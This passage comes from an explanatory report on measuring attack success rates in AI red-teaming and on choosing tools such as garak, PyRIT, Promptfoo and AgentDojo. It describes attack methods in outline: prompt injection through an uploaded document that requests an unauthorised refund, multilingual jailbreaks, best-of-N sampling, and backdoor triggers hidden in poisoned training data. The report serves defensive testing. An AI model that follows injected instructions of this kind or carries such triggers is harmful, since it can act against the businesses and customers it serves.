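*MetaBreak* (2025) describes the judge from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, as reasonably reliable. The judge made no mistakes on one weak attack, where nearly every reply was either a direct refusal or an obvious success, but made some on all the other attacks tested. A judge that does well on replies that are easy to classify may therefore do worse on a subtler attack.

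### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, they can estimate the true success rate. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $r$ the judge's recall (the share of real successes it flags) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of failed attacks it flags). The reported rate $p$ combines the two kinds of flagged reply, and rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

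$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Suppose a judge misses 37% of successes, as in garak's worst case, and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The 5% is an assumption, since Brokman and colleagues don't give a separate false-alarm rate. If the tool reports an ASR of 40%, the true rate is

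$$\theta = \frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.63 - 0.05} = \frac{0.35}{0.58} \approx 60\%$$

Of 1,000 replies, about 603 would be real successes and 397 failures. The judge flags 380 of the successes and 20 of the failures, so the tool reports 400 successes.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% has a large effect on the answer. With no false alarms, the true rate would be 63%, and at 20% it would be 47%.

The same judge can also overstate the rate. If the tool reports 9%, the corrected rate is about 7%. For this judge, false alarms and missed successes cancel out at a true rate of about 12%, and below that there are more false alarms.

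A reported rate of zero is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of failure types. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. The search may also have been too weak, as with the image classifiers that looked robust only because a gradient attack had failed.

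### How many labels a correction needs

The tester has to estimate the recall and the false-alarm rate from hand-labelled replies, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 40% comes from 1,000 replies, and the error rates come from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. A confidence interval that leaves out judge error runs from 37% to 43%, which excludes the corrected rate of 60%. The method that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend includes the uncertainty from the labels and gives an interval from 49% to 73%.

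Most of that width comes from the labels, so running more attacks would barely narrow the interval. In this example, labelling more successes would help most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample first, then using it to decide how many successes and failures to label.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's recall is close to its false-alarm rate. If a judge flags 55% of successes and 47% of failures, the correction divides by the difference, 0.08, so a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 12.5 points. When a judge is near chance, the practical solution is to use a better judge or a person.

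Labels for one model's replies also can't automatically be reused for another model, because the correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled replies as on the test replies.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 63% over 100 attempts, so a model that resists 99% of attempts can still fail on most goals against an attacker who tries 100 times.

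The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict how many goals an attacker will achieve over repeated attempts, because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose a test has ten goals. If each has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker will achieve about 63% of them within 100 attempts. If one goal has a 10% chance and the other nine have none, the average is still 1%, but the attacker will achieve only that one goal, so the success rate after 100 attempts is 10%.

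Feng, Liu and colleagues measured this effect on 159 HarmBench goals in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). With one attempt per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker model called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead. After 1,000, they had succeeded on 93% of the goals and ADV-LLM on 75%.

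Running 1,000 attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict the result from a smaller number, $n$. They assume that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They then use

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A larger fitted value of $\alpha$ means that attacks succeed on the remaining goals more quickly as the number of attempts grows. This follows from the paper's formula, although one passage states the reverse. If attacks have succeeded on 70% of the goals after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 88%.

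In tests, predictions of the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the independence formula to each goal's observed success rate, was off by 12 points. This method assumes that a goal with no success in the first 100 attempts can never succeed.

### Repetition also multiplies false alarms

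Every attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies. After 100 attempts per goal, the tool will report success on over 99% of the goals. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give a reported attack success rate of about 10%. Both figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent.

Schwinn and colleagues found evidence of this in Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested. They then multiplied each attack's rate by the share of replies flagged as successful by the judge that people had confirmed, and Best-of-N's rate became the lowest. The corrected rates may be too low because they leave out any successes the judge missed.

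One recommendation is to collect several replies that the judge flags as successful attacks for each goal, rather than stopping at the first. If only 22% of flagged replies are real successes and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is real is 92%. But a judge may make the same error on every reply to a goal, so a person should still read a few of them.

The correction also has to use the same unit as the ASR. Error rates measured on single replies can't correct a per-goal ASR, because with 20 replies per goal, the judge has 20 chances to find a success and 20 to raise a false alarm. The tester needs to label complete sets of attempts instead.

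A single run may also be unrepresentative, because the attack and the judge both involve chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies both sources of randomness in PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N. It cites earlier work showing that a tester needs several runs to estimate how much the results vary.

### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two success rates has to meet two conditions. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures the quantity it is supposed to. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail on coherence, no matter how many patients it included.

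One of their examples is a 2023 study that compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes settings such as the temperature. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the study reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 replies. GCG used the suffix from its last step and collected only one reply.

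The 89% is therefore close to the rate of getting at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 31% is the success rate for a single attempt, so comparing them can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its search.

The experiment was also repeated with changed settings on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. A higher temperature gave more prompts a small chance of success per reply, which had little effect on the single-reply rate but greatly raised the chance of at least one success in 49.

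Even with equal numbers of attempts, the goals may not measure what the tester intends. Another study reported an ASR of over 80% for political requests that OpenAI's rules supposedly banned. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts against the rules and found only one where a helpful answer would clearly have broken them. Seven others were borderline. Many of the prompts only asked whether the model *could* do something.

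Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one of their calculations, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of the replies from each correctly. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

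The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older test in which attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

### Tracking one system over time

A team that only wants to know whether its own chatbot is getting worse may not need an accurate rate. If the goals, attack, number of attempts and judge stay the same, many of the errors do too. With the judge from the worked example, the reported rate moves in the same direction as the true rate, but only 58% as far. A rise in the reported rate from 40% to 46% would mean a true rise of about 10 points.

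A rough rate can still be useful for detecting changes in a chatbot's safety, provided the change is larger than the normal variation between runs and the judge's error rates stay the same. An update to the chatbot can change those error rates. Suppose the new version gives longer and more hedged replies, so the judge detects only 50% of successful attacks instead of 63%. If the true rate is still 60%, the reported rate would fall from 40% to 32%, and the team would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become safer.

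Training the new version on the test's own goals would also spoil the comparison. A team can guard against both problems by labelling a small sample of replies from each version and keeping some goals out of training.

### What a report must state

Readers can interpret an ASR only if they know how the tester produced it. The table shows what a report should include, with invented figures for a test of the riddle chatbot.

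| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | 50 riddles; success means that a reader could name the answer from the conversation |
| Attack and attempts | Crescendo, one conversation per riddle, with the attacker model's name and version |
| Budget | at most ten messages per riddle; no access to weights |
| Judge | the judge model's name and version, its instructions and its threshold for success |
| Judge's measured error | 200 other labelled conversations with this chatbot: missed 6 of 60 successes, flagged 7 of 140 failures |
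| Target version | model version, system prompt, temperature and dates of the test |
| Result and uncertainty | 12 of 50 riddles (24%); 22% after correction, with a 95% interval from 10% to 39% |

The interval is wide because 50 goals is a small sample. For comparisons between two chatbots or two attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each. They also found that published papers often define the ASR ambiguously, and that readers usually can't recalculate it unless the researchers have kept detailed records. A tester should therefore save the result of every attempt, because nobody can tell from a total of 12 successes how the rate would change with a different number of attempts or a different judge.

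Brokman and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum accuracy for judges. A scanner whose judge fell below that minimum for one kind of failure wouldn't qualify to test for that failure, even if it had plenty of suitable attacks.

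## Which tool covers which failures, and how should one choose?

None of the main open tools covers all three of image classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning agents, so most testers need at least two. The table compares the tools. The release dates for most of the language-model tools come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them from GitHub on 9 November 2026.

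| Tool | Target | Access needed | Method of search | Failure sought | Judge | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | image classifiers | white-box | four fixed attacks | wrong label within a budget | label comparison | included in ART and Torchattacks |
| ART | classifiers, object detectors, classical models | white-box or black-box | gradients, queries, patches | wrong label, poisoning, model theft, privacy leaks | label comparison, for evasion | 1.20.1 (July 2025) |
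| Foolbox | image classifiers | white-box or black-box | gradients, queries | wrong label | label comparison | 3.3.4 (March 2024) |
| garak | language models | black-box | mostly fixed prompts | jailbreaks, injections, leaks, falsehoods | keywords, trained classifiers | 0.17.1 (October 2026) |
| Giskard library | language-model applications | black-box, with a description | prompts written from the description | broken requirements, injections | mainly a language model | giskard-agents 1.0.6 (October 2026) |
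| CyberSecEval | language models | black-box | fixed tasks | insecure code, help with cyberattacks | code rules in its best-known test | version 4 (2025) |
| PyRIT | models and applications | black-box | attacker model, fixed sequences, converters | whatever the tester specifies | rules or a language model | 1.1.0 on GitHub (September 2026), 1.2.1 on PyPI |
| Promptfoo | language-model applications | black-box, with a description | attacks written for the application | leaks, injections, rule-breaking | automated graders | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |
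| DeepTeam | models and applications | black-box | rewritten requests, attacker model | over 50 listed vulnerabilities | language model, pass or fail | 1.0.9 (November 2025) |
| OpenRT | text and image models | mostly black-box | 37 attacks of many kinds | jailbreaks | rules or a language model | January 2026 |
| GPTFuzzer | language models | black-box | mutated templates | jailbreaks | trained classifier | research code (2023) |
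| AgentDojo | agents with tools | black-box | supplied or custom injections | unauthorised actions | code that checks the final state | 0.1.35 (October 2025) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | servers, tools, agents, models | varies by layer | known-flaw rules, model-led audit | software flaws, malicious tools, jailbreaks | rules and a language model | 4.6.9 (November 2026) |
| Petri | models in invented situations | black-box, with control of the system prompt | auditor model | deception and other misconduct | language model | runs on Inspect 0.3.288 (November 2026) |
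| RoAd-RL | policies | white-box | gradients on observations | lower return | return | June 2026 |
| RRLS | policies for simulated robots | ability to run the policy | grid of physical settings, trained adversary | low worst-case return | return | 2024 |
| Adaptive stress testing | control systems in a simulator | black-box | learned adversary or tree search | likely accidents | the tester's definition of failure | several research packages |

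### Why the number of attacks isn't coverage

Ten attack ideas in 20 encodings and five languages make 1,000 prompts, but still only ten ideas. If one idea is to pose as the editor of a puzzle site, and the model has learned to recognize that trick, all 100 versions may fail together. A sixth language would add 200 prompts without adding any ideas, while an eleventh idea would add only 100 prompts.

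The extra versions have some value. Dheekonda and colleagues note that safety training is weakest in languages with little training data, so a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in another language. But a tester should count ideas and versions separately.

Published counts also use different units. Wang and colleagues count nine methods in PyRIT, 18 in HarmBench, 19 in DeepTeam and 37 in their own OpenRT. They include only methods from peer-reviewed papers and treat variants of a method as one, so most of PyRIT's converters probably don't count. But deciding what counts as a separate method takes judgement. OpenRT's list, for example, has separate entries for AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoDAN-R.

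Dreadnode's May 2026 total of over 450 transforms counts converters rather than attacks, which the company counted separately at 45 or more. Some of the transforms are PyRIT converters for role-play, encoding and translation, so the same converter can count toward Dreadnode's total but not toward PyRIT's nine.

Sources report different numbers of attacks in Dreadnode's product. In November, Agent Security Index listed more than 70 attack strategies and 600 transforms, while CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that has agreed to buy Dreadnode, advertised more than 100 strategies. The product may have grown since May, but the difference within the same month suggests that the sources count differently.

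Comparison tables can be wrong about which types of data a tool handles, as well as about totals. Wang and colleagues list PyRIT as a text-only framework, but according to Dheekonda and colleagues it also handles audio, images, video and files.

Mozilla reports that its scanner has 179 community probes in 35 vulnerability families, or about five per family. The number of families is a better guide to the scanner's breadth than the number of probes, provided the families really differ.

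A tester can make a similar count for a particular application. Suppose attacks can reach a garden shop's AI assistant through a customer's message, an uploaded document or a tool's output. The shop's owner worries about four failures: leaked addresses, unauthorised refunds, dangerous advice on pesticides and false promises about delivery. There are then 12 combinations of route and failure. A suite of 1,000 jailbreaks typed as customer messages, all asking for dangerous advice, covers only one of them, while 24 attacks could cover all 12 with two attacks each.

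### Using taxonomies to find gaps

A tester can use published taxonomies to draw up such a grid instead of relying on memory. Three are in common use, each suited to finding a different kind of gap.

NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones. It then sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A team can use these categories to find gaps in its testing, such as attacks during training if it has tested only finished models.

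MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It covers attacks from early research on the target to the final damage, so testers can use it to find gaps in their tests of the stages before and after the prompt. For the garden shop, they might have overlooked how an attacker could get a document into the folder the assistant reads.

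OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists ten major risks for language-model applications and another ten for agents. The first list includes prompt injection, data poisoning and excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job requires). The lists are short enough to go through in an afternoon, but they are of little use for an image classifier.

For each relevant entry, the tester can record the tool used, the attack route, the number of goals and the search budget. Any row left blank marks an entry that has not been tested.

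A tool may add these labels to its report automatically, but a label doesn't show how thorough the test was. For example, OWASP's entry for prompt injection covers both typed instructions and instructions hidden in documents. If one team sends a single typed instruction and another runs 500 adaptive attacks through uploaded files, both reports might carry the same label.

Dreadnode's system attaches its labels to findings, so a reader who sees no finding under "data poisoning" needs to check whether the attacks failed or nobody ran any. CrowdStrike and Dheekonda et al. also list NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the labels. That framework is separate from NIST's taxonomy and describes how an organisation should manage risk, so readers can't use it to tell which attacks are missing.

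Coverage also depends on the scan settings. NVIDIA's introduction to garak says the tool runs all its probes by default, but the probe for agents is an exception, so a report should list the probes that ran.

### What the open tools cover thinly

**Training-time attacks on language models.** ART can poison a classifier's training data, but the language-model tools in the table mostly test finished models. Promptfoo's ModelAudit is a partial remedy. According to Sacra, an investment research site, it inspects model files in more than 42 formats for unsafe code and known flaws. Because it never runs the model, it can't detect harmful behavior learned from poisoned data. Prompting the model is unlikely to reveal such behavior either. If the trigger is a secret three-word phrase, and each word could be any of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, which would take about 32 years to try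 at 1,000 a second.

**Long tasks.** Typical multi-turn attacks last around ten turns, and the 2024 version of AgentDojo does not cover injections that take effect only on a later request. Some commercial tools now explore an agent more freely. Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) describe an audit, introduced in November, in which red-teaming agents study how the target behaves, build a model of its risks and then attack. The audit is part of Giskard Hub, not the open library.

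**Several interacting agents.** Suppose one agent summarises customers' emails and another issues refunds. A line that the first treats as harmless text could act as an instruction to the second, and testing either agent alone would miss this. Six agents that can all write to each other have 30 such one-way links. Dheekonda and colleagues say their system can test multi-agent targets, and they name attacks that spread from agent to agent, but their published case study covers a single model. In OpenRT, "multi-agent" describes attacks in which several models cooperate against one target. Robust-Gymnasium does apply disturbances to teams of reinforcement-learning agents.

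ART's simulated changes in angle and RRLS's friction settings can't reproduce some problems that affect real cameras and machines, such as dirt on a lens or a loose cable.

### An image classifier with available weights

Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera and a classifier to separate glass bottles from plastic ones, and the plant has the classifier's weights. It should start with AutoAttack, which needs little tuning, and run it at several perturbation budgets.

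The second tool should be ART, which covers attacks that AutoAttack leaves out. If 600 of 1,000 photographs keep their correct labels under AutoAttack, the tester can run ART's HopSkipJump on a sample of the 600 with the same norm and budget. Even one success would show that AutoAttack had missed an adversarial example. The tester should try ART's patch attacks next, because someone could put a sticker on a bottle. If the plant retrains the classifier on photographs from outside suppliers, the tester should also consider poisoning.

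A person still has to check the pixel scale and read the code for any defence that a standard attack doesn't fit. Someone also has to stick the printed patch on real bottles, including wet and crushed ones, and send them down the belt.

### A customer-service assistant that reads documents and calls tools

Promptfoo is a good first tool for the garden shop's assistant. It writes attacks for the particular application and can run them against a test copy after every code change. This meets two of the requirements that Agent Security Index suggests for testing agents: attacking the real application instead of the bare model, and testing every release.

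Promptfoo mainly lacks reliable evidence here of what the assistant did. AgentDojo can provide it, because it checks the final state with ordinary code. The team would have to rebuild the shop's tools in AgentDojo with invented orders and customers. In one test case, an uploaded receipt might contain a hidden line asking for a refund on somebody else's order, and a short function would then check the list of refunds.

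Pairing each of twelve customer requests with each of five attacker goals gives 60 cases. AgentDojo's own attacks are old, so the team should use a newer one such as PIMiner, which makes up to ten attempts per case, or up to 600 in all. If none succeeds, the true success rate per case could still be nearly 5%, even if the 60 cases were a random sample of the attacks the shop might face.

If the shop installs tools or skills (packaged instructions for an agent) from other developers, it should also scan them with AI-Infra-Guard. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) reports that in Tencent's test on 5,520 labelled samples, the scanner wrongly flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of harmless skills, depending on the judge model. A shop with 200 harmless skills would therefore get between about 2 and 37 false alarms. The share of flags that are wrong could be much larger than the almost one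 in five that Help Net Security infers from the higher rate. At that rate, if the shop also had five malicious skills and the scanner caught them all, 37 of its 42 flags would be false.

Human testers need to decide what counts as a failure. For example, a £10 goodwill refund may be sensible when a rose bush dies but a mistake when the customer asks for one every week. People who know the shop's procedures should also spend a few days trying to cheat it, because the descriptions used to create automated attacks often leave out informal rules. Somebody should read the transcripts of the successful attacks and a sample of the failed ones.

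### A driving policy

A team with a driving policy and a simulator should start by using adaptive stress testing, available in packages such as the AST Toolbox, to search for likely accidents. If the team is choosing among several policies, it can also run them all through the same dangerous situations in SafeBench.

Adaptive stress testing tends to miss deliberate attacks because they are very unlikely in ordinary traffic. For example, if a crash requires a particular sensor error at five steps in a row, and each error has a natural probability of 0.001, the sequence has a probability of one in a thousand trillion. The search would rank it far below a crash caused by a cyclist's wobble, even though an attacker who controls the sensor could produce it every time.

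The second tool should therefore be a learned adversary that alters the policy's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues have published code for one, but they tested it on simulated robots, so the team would have to adapt it. RoAd-RL is a simpler starting point and already includes a motorway driver. Any failure it finds is a real weakness, but its attacks are based only on the current step, so a policy that passes still needs to be tested against the learned adversary.

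Engineers have to supply the probabilities for pedestrians, weather and sensor errors, and check them against recorded traffic. They also have to judge which crashes a competent driver could have avoided, and try to reproduce the most plausible ones outside the original simulator.

### Checking that a tool is maintained

A tool's release date can be a misleading guide to how recently its code changed. DeepTeam's latest release was a year old in November 2026, but its developers had changed the code on 23 October, so a user who installs the released version misses a year of changes. AgentDojo's latest release came out in October 2025, and its code last changed in June 2026. FuzzyAI had no published releases and no code changes after February.

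A tool's age matters more for a suite of public jailbreaks or a list of known software flaws than for a stable method such as PGD. For jailbreaks and known flaws, a tester should check when the developers last updated the attacks themselves, since recent changes might affect only the documentation.

Hosted tools carry the additional risk that the company may shut them down. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, reports that OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, after a month of read-only access for existing users. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as a replacement. Gonzales warns that a release process may still approve a new version when a test has silently stopped running. A team can prevent this by blocking the release whenever expected test results are missing.

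### Who owns the tools

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. By 17 April, Promptfoo's GitHub page described the project as part of OpenAI, so the purchase appears to be complete. The code still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to maintain the open-source tools and keep supporting models from many providers.

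The licence would let anyone continue from the latest open version if OpenAI lost interest, but they would need people to write new attacks. Agent Security Index lists a limit of 10,000 free probes a month for the community edition. If each attack counts as one probe, a suite of 200 attacks would reach that limit after 50 runs, so a team that tests every code change should check the limit first.

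OpenAI now owns a tool that customers use to compare its models with competitors' models. As the owner, it can influence which attacks receive attention and which model is the default judge. This doesn't show that the results are biased, and the open code makes some kinds of bias easier to find. A team comparing providers should still save the attacks, run the same set on every model, and have people or a judge model from another company check a sample.

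The same caution applies to testing tools from Microsoft, Meta and Tencent, which also develop language models. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, don't have this commercial conflict, and Anthropic gave Petri to a non-profit to reduce it.

CrowdStrike's purchase of Dreadnode was still pending at the last report. CrowdStrike announced a definitive agreement on 3 November 2026 and plans to add automated AI testing to its Falcon security platform. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) cites press reports of a price of about $95 million and says the deal was expected to close by 31 January 2027. *CrowdStrike Aktie*, a German investor article on the company's third-quarter results, listed the purchase as still open in the current quarter. Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026)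 points out that the announced integrations are plans, not independent evidence that the product works.

Dreadnode's testing agent uses the company's open-source development kit, so a team that relies on the kit should keep a copy of the version it uses, along with the generated scripts and results.

Commercial alternatives may also become less independent of each other. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler as the owner of SPLX, another red-teaming platform, and TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa* reports that CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler as well. If both deals close, CrowdStrike will own two of the six commercial platforms in the index, and customers who use one to check the other will no longer get a second opinion from a separate company.
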